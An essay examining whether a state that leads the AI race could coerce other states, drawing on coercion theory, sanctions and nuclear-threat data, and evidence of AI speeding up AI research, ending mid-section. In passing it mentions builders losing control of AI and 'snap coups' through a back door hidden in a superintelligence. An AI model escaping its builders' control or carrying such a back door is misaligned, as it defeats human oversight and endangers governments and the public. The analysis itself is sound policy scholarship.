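# Whether the winner of an AI race could coerce other states beyond their power to resist

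## The claim and the steps it depends on

States, above all the United States and China, are competing over artificial intelligence (AI). Some writers think one country could win this competition outright. They argue that the first country to build AI far better than anyone else's could set any tariffs and make any demands it liked, and no other country could match it, punish it or refuse. Ordinarily, a country that faces a new tariff can impose one of its own, sell elsewhere, or wait for the other side's importers to complain. A country that faces a military threat can arm, find allies or threaten back. These writers claim that a large enough lead in AI would remove all of these options.

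The country with the most capable AI is the leader, and any country behind it is a trailing state. Many trailing states are middle powers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out that scholars of international relations have never agreed on a definition of "middle power". In debates about AI, the term usually means a state with real industry and institutions that does not build the most capable models itself.

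### What the race is about

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Developers train it on very large quantities of data, which produces a long list of numbers called the model's weights. Whoever holds the weights can run the model. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Training and running a model both require compute, or computing capacity, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. A country can therefore lead by having better models or by having more compute to run them. These leads differ because a thief can copy weights like any other file but can't copy a data centre.

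The United States currently leads in both AI models and chips, and China is the only other country that builds frontier models. *Trump says the U.S. leads China 'by a lot' in AI* (Tuquero, 2026) reports that industry leaders and experts put Chinese models only a few months behind American ones. The American lead in chips is much wider. *The AI Balance of Power* (Segal, 2026) reports that, as of May 2025, the United States had about 75 percent of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters and China had 15 percent.

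Most versions of the claim concern AI that does not exist yet. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence would be far more capable, perhaps as far ahead of people as people are of frogs. AGI might lead to superintelligence quickly, because AI research is itself a cognitive task. If AI systems can do that research, they can build systems that do it even better. Researchers call this feedback loop an intelligence explosion. It could come from software improvements alone, or also from better chips and faster chip production. Rendall and colleagues think the heavy use of AI coding agents in AI engineering may already be an early stage of it.

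The philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for what the winner would gain is a decisive strategic advantage. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he defined it as a superiority "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", as quoted by Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis. A state could be the strongest in the world by a wide margin, as the United States was in the 1990s, without coming near that level of superiority. The definition requires only the ability to dominate the world, so a state that chose not to would still have the advantage.

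### Who argues that the winner would dominate

The best-known case for the claim is *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024) by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, who writes that superintelligence will give "a decisive economic and military advantage". He argues that this advantage would come from speed, because billions of automated scientists and engineers, each better than the best human one, would produce a century's worth of military invention in less than a decade. Robot factories would also raise economic growth to tens of percent a year and make millions of drones and missile interceptors.

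Aschenbrenner illustrates such a lead with the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and had had time to dig in, but the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in guided munitions, sensors and stealth. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner expects a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to give as large an advantage, or a lead of only months if the intelligence explosion is rapid. The example is good evidence that a country with a technological lead can destroy an army in open country, but much weaker evidence that it can make another state obey, since the Iraqi government survived the defeat and stayed in power for another twelve years.

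Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, holds a related view. Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which Mateusz quotes, describes a coalition of democracies that would have "robust military superiority" and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) argues more forcefully that a country with powerful AI would have the equivalent of 100 million geniuses, and could assign ten million each to military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research and other work. Against a country three years behind, Amodei writes, it could be like an army of Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen.

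Both writers argue that AI would lead to military and economic strength. Dictating terms of trade would be one of many uses of that strength, and neither writer builds the case around tariffs.

Aschenbrenner and Amodei both recommend seeking the advantage. Aschenbrenner wants the United States and its allies to win and keep a healthy lead, partly for safety, because a leader two years ahead, unlike one two months ahead, could slow down at a dangerous moment and still stay ahead. The United States would then use its lead to enforce safety rules on everyone else. Amodei wants democracies to share chips and chip-making equipment among themselves, deny them to adversaries, and make staying outside the coalition steadily less attractive, though each member would keep full authority over its own affairs. Much of this is bargaining over access to something valuable, which is milder than domination.

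People in Washington usually state the idea without explaining the mechanism. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI first. On 14 September 2026, President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a hoax in a series of posts described in *‘I am the Hoax Buster’* (Stan, 2026). *Trump tells Americans not to ‘kill the golden goose’* (2026) reports that he also wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and argued that China would benefit most from a slowdown. The slogan does not specify what the winner wins or over whom.

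### Those who warn of it

Other writers accept that superintelligence might bring dominance but advise against racing for it. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from their opponents' assumptions that superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage to the first state that has it, and that states are rational and know this. They argue that racing is self-defeating on these assumptions. A rival that sees itself losing has every reason to attack before the leader finishes, both sides have every reason to skimp on safety, and whoever ended up in charge of the winning system might be too powerful for a democracy to restrain. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark similarly criticises Amodei's coalition strategy as "fundamentally flawed" and contrary to American security interests.

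Fear of being coerced can do damage even if the claim is false. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND Corporation essay, Mazarr observes that if the United States or China thought the other was close to superintelligence, it might fear economic, technological and military subjugation. A government in that position acts on what it believes about its rival's AI, which is harder for outsiders to measure than missiles are to count.

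Tom Davidson (2026), of the research group Forethought, treats total American dominance as a real possibility. He advises middle powers against trying to build frontier models, because catching up looks too hard. He says they should instead build what superintelligence would need from the physical world, such as factories, robots, batteries and semiconductors, and that those with nuclear weapons should keep a second strike, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. If dominance still looks imminent, he says, middle powers should demand a pause and press for a superintelligence that refuses to crush them.

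Many people who disagree about policy accept the same premise, but their agreement is not strong support for it. Those giving the warnings mostly adopt the premise from the advocates to show where it leads, and do not test it separately.

### Three doctrines about advanced AI

The premise also has many opponents. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts the public statements of researchers, executives and officials into three camps. In the dominance doctrine, automated AI research makes a lead insurmountable, and the lead produces weapons and defences that no one can match. The leader can then neutralise its opponents by threat or by force, with little harm to itself. Aschenbrenner is the main source for this doctrine.

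Adherents of the extinction doctrine accept almost all of this forecast of the technology. They expect fast progress and immensely powerful AI, but they also expect the builders to lose control of it, so that no human wins the race. The replacement doctrine is a looser family of views. Its adherents expect AI to take over many or even most human tasks, more cheaply and at greater scale, while states remain separate and no one country gains the means to overpower the rest. They see AI as a very large case of ordinary technological change. Many of them, including Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, also expect slow progress, though progress has been faster than they forecast.

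Amadori and colleagues warn that the camps overlap. They quote one of Amodei's essays to illustrate dominance and place another, about curing diseases and automating jobs, under replacement. A survey of statements cannot establish who is right, but it does show two assumptions behind the claim about coercion.

The claim assumes that the leader controls its AI, which proponents of the extinction doctrine deny. It also assumes that the leader is a country, but private companies build the frontier models. Segal describes how Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out in late 2025 and early 2026 over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, after which the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. Amadori and colleagues consider a more extreme possibility, "snap coups", in which whoever operates a superintelligence, or has hidden a back door in it, takes over the government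 that paid for it. If either assumption fails, there may still be a winner of some kind, but no government could use the win to impose tariffs and demands on other states.

The same four writers, Amadori, Behrens, Alfour and Miotti, have also set out scenarios for a race that no international agreement restrains. The race ends in one of three ways: one state gains a decisive strategic advantage, people lose control of the AI, or a trailing superpower sees that delay hurts its chances and attacks the leader's AI programme, starting a great-power war. A middle power can influence none of this alone. It may resort to what the group calls the Vassal's Wager, allying itself with one superpower in the hope that its patron wins and then respects its sovereignty. The follow-up, *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, recommends that these states bind themselves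 together by treaty and stop superintelligence from being built. The scenarios show clearly what follows if the claim is true, but they don't test it, because the study assumes from the start that access to AI capability overwhelmingly determines geopolitical outcomes.

### The argument in five premises

Between "a country has the best AI" and "no country can refuse it" lie five separate steps:

1. The lead grows instead of shrinking.
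2. Other states cannot copy the leader's AI in time, whether by buying it, stealing it, hiring the people who made it, or distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.
3. The lead turns into overwhelming economic or military power.
4. That power makes other states comply.
5. Trailing states have no effective counter-leverage: nothing they can withhold, destroy or threaten that would cost the leader more than its demand is worth.

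The first premise is easy to misread because a lead can be measured in two ways. The time lag is how many months a follower needs to reach the leader's present level. The capability gap is how much better the leader's AI is now. Suppose a follower stays six months behind. If AI improves by two units a year on some scale, the gap is one unit. If an intelligence explosion raises the pace to twenty units a year, the gap is ten units. The capability gap can therefore grow tenfold while the time lag stays the same. Proponents sometimes predict a longer lag and sometimes only a wider gap, and the second prediction is easier to defend.

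Experts disagree about how easily rivals could copy the leader's AI. Sullivan and Feldman (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, describe one group that expects rivals to imitate breakthroughs quickly and another that expects catching up to become slower and more expensive. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, leans towards the first view. It argues that open models have repeatedly closed the gap with the frontier within months, so a state can, at least for now, have AI good enough for its strategic purposes without building a frontier model. Even Aschenbrenner did not think in 2024 that the second premise held, arguing that American laboratories were so badly guarded that China could steal the key algorithms or the finished weights and launch its own intelligence explosion. Aschenbrenner wanted better security to make the premise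 true.

The third premise raises a different kind of problem. Rendall and colleagues report the objection that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they change anything. A state that leads the race and has a perfect design for a missile shield still has to build it, and its rivals can watch and respond during construction.

People who argue for dominance often treat the third and fourth premises as one, as in the Gulf War example, but a stronger state doesn't always get compliance. Mateusz lists Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was far stronger than its opponents by every measure and still failed to get the political outcome it wanted. The fifth premise is also separate, because a leader that could hurt a state badly may still fail to coerce it if that state can hurt the leader in return, most obviously with nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner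 thinks superintelligence could find and disable these weapons before launch. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, replies that states could defeat such methods with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

An argument that depends on five steps is weaker than it seems on a quick reading. If each premise has an 80 percent chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all five are true is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 percent. These numbers are only an illustration. A proponent could fairly reply that a sufficiently extreme intelligence explosion would make all five premises likely together, so anyone confident of such an explosion should give the later premises well over 80 percent. Much of the disagreement about the claim is about how extreme the explosion would be.

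### A weak and a strong version

How many of the steps must hold depends on how strong the claim is. In the weak version, the leader gets better terms from other states, such as a lower tariff on its exports, a vote in an international body, a military base, or a promise not to buy a rival's equipment. Mateusz describes a position like this, in which a state has a privileged place in negotiations but still has to compromise.

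This version does not need the first premise, because even a shrinking lead is useful while it lasts. Nor does it need the fifth, because counter-leverage reduces what a leader can demand but may not eliminate it. The third premise can also drop the word "overwhelming". The weaker claim requires only that others do not yet have an adequate substitute for what the leader has, and that the advantage is useful enough that some states will give something up for it or to avoid its use against them. Large economies and the owners of scarce technologies have long had this kind of leverage.

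The strong version of the claim, in which no state can refuse, depends on all five premises, with one exception. The lead would not have to keep growing, as the first premise requires, if a lead of a few months were already enough to disarm everyone else. The other four premises must hold against every trailing state, including those with nuclear weapons, and for demands that threaten a state's survival as well as for tariffs. If even one country could safely refuse a demand that threatened its survival, the strong version would be false. The winner might still be able to coerce a small state that rents all its AI from the winner and has few weapons, even if it could not coerce China, so whether coercion works may depend on the state and the demand.

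## When superior power makes other states comply

The fourth premise is that overwhelming power makes other states comply. We can test it without a forecast about AI, because strong states have long threatened weaker ones and political scientists have counted how often the weaker ones gave in. An AI leader would need enforcement capacity, which is the ability to harm a state that refuses a demand in ways that state can neither avoid nor return. Even if the leader had this capacity, the other government would still decide whether to comply.

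### Taking, compelling and deterring

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling drew the distinctions that most later writers use. The book's first chapter, "The Diplomacy of Violence", separates taking a thing by force from making its owner hand it over. A state can take the thing if it is stronger than the owner, but to coerce the owner it has to know what the owner values and fears, and arrange matters so that giving in is better for the owner than refusing. Force alone "can only accomplish what requires no collaboration". For example, a navy can close a port without anyone's consent, but it can't pass a law in the country behind the port.

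Much of what the leader is supposed to gain requires other states to cooperate. A government can raise its own tariffs alone, but if it wants another government to lower tariffs or not retaliate against new ones, that government has to decide to do so.

In the 1991 Gulf War, which Aschenbrenner uses to illustrate a decisive lead, the American-led coalition threatened to use force unless Iraq left Kuwait. Iraq refused despite the coalition's superior power, and its army left only when the coalition drove it out.

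Schelling also distinguishes between two kinds of threat. Deterrence aims to stop a state from starting something, and compellence, a word Schelling coined, aims to make it do something. *The Art of Commitment*, the book's second chapter, explains why compellence is usually harder. A state that deters can set up its defences and wait, because the opponent has to make the next move. A state that compels has to move first and set a deadline, since otherwise the target can put off complying for ever. It also has to say how much is enough, because a demand to "go back", unlike "stop where you are", leaves open how far.

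Deterrence and compellence both require assuring the target that it will not be punished if it complies. A state being deterred sees this confirmed each day that it stays put and is not attacked, but a state being compelled has to take the assurance on trust. In Schelling's example, a state told to move back a mile must believe that it will not then be told to move back another.

### Failing to match and still resisting

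Trailing states by definition lack capability comparable to the leader's, but they may not need it to resist coercion. Resisting means making the coercion fail or making it too damaging to the leader to be worthwhile.

In January 1968 North Korea seized an American intelligence ship, the USS *Pueblo*, and imprisoned its crew. North Korea had no nuclear weapons and was far weaker than the United States. The United States demanded the ship back and threatened force. North Korea held the crew for eleven months, freed them after an American general signed an apology, and still has the ship. *Standoffs*, a chapter of Sechser and Fuhrmann's 2017 book on nuclear coercion, counts this as a failed American threat. The chapter adds that an extreme demand can't explain the failure, because letting the Americans go would have done North Korea little material harm. *What Canada Knows About American Power*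 (Samson 2026) reports that Canada had still not accepted an American tariff ultimatum two months after it was issued in July 2026.

A state can refuse to give in to a threat and still lose the war that follows. In autumn 1939 the Soviet Union demanded a naval base, islands and a change of border from Finland. Finland refused, and the Soviet army invaded on 30 November. After more than three months of fighting, Finland kept its independence but gave up more land than the Soviet Union had originally demanded. The war killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers, according to Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*.

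### The target's decision

A simple inequality describes the choice a threatened state faces. Let *p* be the probability that the leader carries out its threat if the target refuses, *D* the damage this would do, and *C* the cost of conceding. The target complies when

*p* × *D* > *C*

Suppose the leader threatens damage worth 100, and the target thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the leader will carry out the threat. Refusing then has an expected loss of 30, so the target will give up something worth 20 but not something worth 40.

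Superior power raises *D*, but a larger *D* doesn't help if *p* is very small. If a nuclear attack would do damage worth 10,000, but the target sees only one chance in a thousand that anyone would use a nuclear weapon over this particular dispute, the expected cost of refusing is 10. The target therefore refuses and keeps the thing worth 20. Sechser and Fuhrmann think this is the usual situation because nuclear weapons can't seize a city intact or rescue hostages, using them would bring a ruinous backlash, and the state making the demand seldom has its own survival at stake.

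Threats that would do little harm to the state making them can work better. In June 1945 French troops had occupied part of northern Italy against the wishes of their allies, and the French government meant to annex it. President Truman told Charles de Gaulle that the French army would receive no more American supplies until it withdrew. According to Schelling, the French depended absolutely on those supplies, and the threat worked. Stopping the supplies would have done almost no harm to the United States, so *p* was close to one.

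The inequality so far assumes that a state which complies is safe. If punishment still comes with probability *q*, complying only lowers the risk from *p* to *q*, and the condition becomes (*p* − *q*) × *D* > *C*. With the first set of numbers and a *q* of 15 percent, the target gives up 20 by conceding to avoid an expected loss of 15, so it refuses. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) suggests that something like this happened before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Saddam Hussein had little reason to satisfy American demands about weapons if he expected the United States to remove him whatever he did. Libyan ruler Muammar al-Gadhafi accepted a similar bargain in 2003, after repeatedly asking for and getting assurances that the United States would not seek to overthrow him. In 2011 the United States intervened against his regime, which presumably gave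 other governments reason to doubt such assurances.

### Why strength can make a threat fail

The target also has to consider what the leader will demand next. Let *F* be the expected loss from the further demands that complying would invite. The target then complies only if *p* × *D* > *C* + *F*.

With the original numbers, a target facing a moderately strong leader loses 30 by refusing and 20 by making the concession. The target thinks there is a 20 percent chance that conceding will bring another demand, worth 25, so *F* is 5. Its total loss from conceding is 25, which is less than 30, so it complies. If the leader is stronger, its threat is more believable, so *p* rises to 40 percent and the loss from refusing rises to 40. But a leader this strong has little reason to stop at one demand, and the target puts the chance of a second at 90 percent. *F* rises to 22.5 and the total loss from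 conceding rises to 42.5, so the target refuses a demand that it would have accepted from a weaker state.

In *Goliath's Curse*, part of an argument developed over several works, the political scientist Todd Sechser (2010) tries to explain why states' threats often fail even though they usually target much weaker opponents. A target that gives in acquires a reputation for giving in, which harms it. The challenger could compensate by asking for less or by offering something in return, but Sechser argues that strong challengers tend to underestimate the harm and so compensate too little.

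The formal version in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* shows more exactly where the failures come from. A leader and a target dispute something worth 1. If they fight, the leader wins all of it with probability *w*, and each side suffers losses whoever wins. A target whose losses would be *c* expects 1 − *w* − *c* from a war, so it will hand over any share up to *w* + *c* to avoid war. If *w* is 0.6, a tough target with losses of 0.1 will concede up to 0.7, and a weak target with losses of 0.3 will concede up to 0.9.

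If the leader knows whether its target is tough, it demands exactly as much as the target will concede and always gets it. Greater power then increases the demand but not the success rate. A leader that doesn't know must choose between a safe demand of 0.7 and a gamble on 0.9, which leads to war if the target is tough. If the leader would also lose 0.1 from the damage of war, the gamble is better on average when the chance of a tough target is below one half. If war would do the leader no damage, that threshold rises to two thirds. Stronger leaders therefore gamble more, and more of their threats fail.

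Now suppose both sides expect a later dispute that matters half as much to them as this one. A weak target that concedes has shown that it is weak, and will face a demand of 0.9 again. If it refuses, the leader will think it is tough and demand only 0.7. The prospect of that smaller demand is enough to make the weak target refuse any first demand above 0.8. It would fight over a demand of 0.85, for example, which it would have accepted in a single dispute.

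In Sechser's model, the powerful leader fails more often but still does better on average, because its successes are larger and its failures hurt it less. Power can therefore be well worth having even if other states often refuse the leader's demands.

Cebul and colleagues accept the pattern but explain it more simply: the target refuses because it expects more demands whether or not it gives in, so it keeps what it has for now. They argue that power makes threats more believable and assurances less so, but leave open which effect is larger. In March 2018 they gave 1,028 Americans a hypothetical crisis in which China demands that the United States recognise Chinese sovereignty over islands that Japan administers. They varied whether China or the United States was the stronger power in the region, and whether China had kept an earlier bargain with Vietnam or gone back for more. When China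 was stronger, respondents found its threat more credible and its promise of restraint less credible. They found the promise more credible when China had kept the earlier bargain. The respondents were ordinary citizens with nothing at stake, so the results are evidence of how people reason and only indirect evidence of what governments do.

In 1939, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania received Soviet demands for military bases at about the same time as Finland, and they agreed. The Soviet Union annexed all three in the summer of 1940, so accepting the bases did not preserve their independence.

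An AI leader might find assurances even harder to give. If the first premise holds and its lead keeps growing, a promise it makes now will bind it less and less. A state that expects this has a reason to refuse early, while refusal still does the leader some harm. A leader could try to build a reputation for restraint, as Cebul and colleagues recommend, but that takes time, and in the fastest AI scenarios there would be very little of it.

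Treisman (2004), however, shows with a series of models that a state with limited resources and several challengers may do better to give in to one of them, to keep enough resources to deter the rest. When the losses from fighting are high enough, conceding is the only equilibrium in these models. A small state facing an AI leader and a hostile neighbour could be in this position.

### The record of military threats

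*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser, 2011) provides the data that most of this debate now relies on. The dataset covers 210 episodes in which one or more states explicitly demanded a material change from another state and threatened military force if it refused. Demands can concern territory, reparations, leaders or policies, including import tariffs. The dataset excludes threats between states already at war, threats against non-state groups, and demands not stated openly. The target complied in full in 87 of the 210 episodes.

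| State making the threat | Threats | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| All | 210 | 41.4% |
| Spent more on its military than the target | 163 | 36.2% |
| Spent less on its military than the target | 47 | 59.6% |
| Had nuclear weapons when the target had none | 33 | 18.2% |
| Had no such nuclear advantage | 177 | 45.8% |

The stronger side did worse, as Sechser's theory would predict. But these are simple comparisons, and the theory is not the only explanation. Weak states probably make threats only when they have some special reason to expect success, while strong states can risk making threats that fail. The spending comparison also treats a state that spends slightly more than its target the same as one that spends a hundred times more, so it is little help in judging the effect of overwhelming superiority.

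Sechser and Fuhrmann examined the nuclear cases more closely, counting a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger used no force. By this stricter standard, nuclear-armed challengers succeeded 20 percent of the time and non-nuclear challengers 32 percent. Against targets without nuclear weapons, nuclear challengers succeeded 16 percent of the time. After adjusting for the conventional balance, the stakes and other factors, they could not statistically distinguish nuclear from non-nuclear challengers. They therefore found no advantage from nuclear weapons, but did not show that the weapons hurt. The result held under four other measures of nuclear superiority, including arsenal size.

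Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, are less dismissive of nuclear compellence. They find that it succeeded about 30 percent of the time, a low rate for the most destructive weapons that exist, but argue that a large advantage in the ability to do nuclear damage should help when the two sides had not taken it into account before the crisis.

### The record of economic sanctions

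*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott, contains the best-known count of economic sanctions. Its 1990 edition covered 115 cases from 1914 to 1990 and reported 40 successes, or 34 percent. In 1990 Hufbauer and Schott told Congress that sanctions would probably get Iraq out of Kuwait within a year or two.

Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, re-examined the 40 successes and accepted five, about 4 percent of the 115 cases. Pape argued that direct or indirect force had settled 18 of the others. In eight there was no evidence that the target had made the concession, six were not really sanctions, and three were impossible to judge. Pape thinks nationalism explains much of the low success rate, since people will put up with a good deal of hardship to avoid yielding to foreigners. Governments can also find substitutes for the goods they lose, or shift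 the hardship onto groups that don't support them.

Elliott disputed the recount, and Pape answered in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. They disagree partly about what counts as success. If a state imposes sanctions, goes to war and then gets what it wanted, Pape gives the sanctions no credit, but someone who sees them as one tool among several might give them some. The third edition of Hufbauer and colleagues' study (2007) extended the statistical analysis to 174 case studies. A fair estimate of the success rate is probably between Pape's 4 percent and the original 34 percent, and even the higher figure means that sanctions usually fail.

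The poor record of sanctions at toppling governments or ending wars doesn't show that a state leading in AI would fail to get a lower tariff. Pape separates sanctions, which seek political concessions, from trade wars, which seek better terms of trade, and says that economic pressure in trade negotiations is routine and can be useful.

### The American atomic monopoly

From August 1945 to August 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, which makes these years the closest historical case to the claim. In September 1945 it pressed the Soviet Union for changes to the Soviet-backed governments of Romania and Bulgaria, and by the end of the year it had obtained little more than a promise to add a few opposition ministers. In June 1946 it proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control dangerous atomic work everywhere, inspect for violations, and punish them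 without any state having a veto. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm first, would not accept the plan, and kept building a bomb.

Soviet troops left northern Iran in the spring of 1946, after American diplomatic pressure and an Iranian promise of oil rights. Truman later said he had sent Stalin an ultimatum, but historians have found no record of one. When the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, the United States sent bombers to Britain and supplied the city by air. Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949, probably mostly because the airlift had removed the reason for continuing it. Three months later the Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb.

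The nuclear monopoly thus failed to secure the two things the United States wanted most, freer governments in Eastern Europe and a halt to the Soviet bomb. The inequality helps to explain why. The threatened damage was limited, since the United States had only about a dozen bombs in mid-1947 and the Soviet army could have responded by marching into Western Europe. The United States was also unlikely to carry out the threat, because its public had just finished one war and did not want another. The concessions were enormous for the Soviet Union, which would have had to give up a buffer against invasion and accept permanent inferiority in the weapon that mattered most.

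The United States also never really tried to coerce other states with its nuclear monopoly. *Standoffs* lists no explicit American compellent threat against any country during the monopoly, or at any time before 1961. A believer in the dominance doctrine can fairly say that the monopoly shows only what happens when the leading state declines to use its advantage, but the causes of that reluctance could recur. Any American president would have struggled to explain to voters a peacetime threat to destroy cities over the government of Romania, and Soviet leaders could see that.

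### Concessions that leave no trace

All of these counts begin with a threat or a sanction, so they miss states that may give way earlier because they are certain to lose. For decades after 1945, Finland, which had fought the Soviet Union twice, avoided foreign policies that would offend it, mostly without receiving an ultimatum. If power works mainly this way, the recorded threats are the cases in which the target was unusually stubborn or the stakes unusually high, and their low success rate is no guide to how much states gain from power overall. Research on sanctions supports part of this. A significant number of attempts end at the threat stage, before any sanctions begin, and these produce larger concessions than the sanctions that states impose.

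Sechser and Fuhrmann tested for this problem in their nuclear data. If nuclear states made threats only over the hardest issues, their demands should concern territory or leadership more often than other states' demands do. But only 51 percent of nuclear states' demands concern these issues, compared with 72 percent of other states' demands. They also estimated jointly whether a state would make a threat and whether it would succeed, and nuclear weapons still made no difference. These checks are sensible, but neither can count concessions that a government made silently to avoid being asked. Sechser's decision to exclude unstated demands made the data cleaner, but it left open whether nuclear weapons produce such concessions.

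The selection argument also creates a problem for those who use it. *Coercion, Survival, and War* points out that coercion should in theory always succeed, because a sensible state would choose it only when it expected the target to give in. Yet more than half of the recorded threats failed to win full compliance. Some of those threats were probably gambles that were reasonable at the time, but others came from leaders who misjudged their targets. Better AI might help leaders judge how much a target will bear, but it would do less to make their promises believable.

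The other reply is that superintelligence might make force so easy to use that consent stops mattering. Sechser's model supports this up to a point. If the leader's chance of winning a war rises from 0.6 to 0.95 in the earlier example, even the tough target expects war to leave it with less than nothing, so both the tough and the weak target would hand over the entire prize. The leader no longer has to guess which it faces, and the weak target gains nothing by pretending to be tough. Strength therefore tends to produce refusals when the leader could still be beaten, or would at least lose a lot by fighting, and this tendency disappears when victory is nearly certain.

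Real governments have refused at odds close to that. In 2001 the Taliban government of Afghanistan would not hand over Osama bin Laden to the United States. It lost power within three months but was back twenty years later. The United States had a better chance of taking Kabul that winter than of prevailing in the country over two decades, which depended on whether Afghans would cooperate with the government it supported. A leader in AI with millions of tireless machines for policing and labour might win the long contest too. It could seize mines, ports and farmland and work them without the local population, so fewer of the things on Schelling's list would require collaboration.

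Such a leader would be relying on conquest, which is different from being able to make demands that no one refuses. It would need large numbers of the machines and would have to use them, or be clearly willing to, against every state that refused, including states that could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Some of what it wanted would also stay out of reach, because an occupying army can seize goods but can't make people abroad buy the leader's exports.

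## What would make an AI lead grow instead of shrink

A state that could win any war with few losses would avoid many of the difficulties strong states have had in coercing weak ones. Whether AI could put a state that far ahead depends partly on whether a lead in AI grows or shrinks. People who expect it to grow often call the race winner-take-all, meaning that a small early lead becomes large and permanent. Few technological leads have been like that. The American atomic monopoly was a large lead, but it lasted only four years. A car maker can stay slightly ahead of its rivals for decades without driving any of them out of business.

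An AI lead could become permanent if it grew until nobody could catch up, or if the leader used a temporary advantage to stop everyone else, for example by disabling their data centres.

### How AI could speed up AI research

Most arguments that a lead will grow start from the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion. A company uses its best model to write code, design experiments and look for better ways of training, so each model speeds up work on the next. A company in a trailing state has weaker models, so its research speeds up less and it falls further behind.

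AI companies have already begun using their models to help develop new ones. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, cites Anthropic's figure that its model Claude led more than 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. Tom's Hardware describes an internal Anthropic test in which each new model tries to speed up training code. The best speed-up rose from about three times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. Faster training code directly helps build the next model.

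METR, a group that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining how much AI had sped up Anthropic's progress. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. Faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of it to AI assistance. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

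This is good evidence that AI speeds up AI research, but it isn't evidence that the leader is pulling away, because METR compared Anthropic with its own past rather than with its rivals, which also use AI in their research.

### What slows the feedback down

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) calculates that researchers would have to work nine times as fast to double a company's progress without extra compute. The calculation assumes that better software and more training compute each contribute half of that progress, so software would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Software progress itself needs both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If these are equally important, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times the labour.

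Estimates suggest that a company needs roughly ten times the labour to double its progress. Cotra's range is four to nine times, which rises to perhaps ten because easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

Experiments also take time to run. If a researcher spends a week designing an experiment and the computers then take three weeks to run it, an AI that designs it ten times as fast cuts the cycle from 28 days to about 22. Better AI can choose better experiments or learn more from small ones, but it can't make the chips run faster or build a data centre overnight.

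Diminishing returns determine whether this feedback keeps speeding up progress. Suppose each improvement makes research 20 percent faster, but the next improvement takes 30 percent more work. Each improvement then takes about 8 percent longer than the one before, so progress slows down even though the AI keeps getting better at research. If the next improvement takes only 10 percent more work, each one takes about 8 percent less time. If the first took a month, an infinite series of improvements would take twelve months in total. No real process could continue like that forever, but it would only have to continue for a while to produce an intelligence explosion.

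Diminishing returns could help trailing states, because extending the frontier would then take more resources than catching up to it. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) takes this argument from Brundage and Werner, who point to diminishing returns from adding compute and data. The paper also gives the main reason for doubt, which is that AI might find more efficient training algorithms, and the returns from these need not diminish in the same way. Nobody yet knows how fast the returns from better algorithms fall when AI does most of the research.

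### A leader, a follower and the gap between them

The feedback could speed up the leader, the follower or both. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, has a model that helps to separate these cases. Gan built it to study treaties that pause AI development. In the model, the leader improves through its own research, and the follower improves in two ways:

follower's monthly progress = its own research + *δ* × (leader's level − follower's level)

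The last term is diffusion, the spread of the leader's knowledge through publication, copying or theft. Each month it closes a fraction *δ* of the capability gap, so a follower that is further behind gains more.

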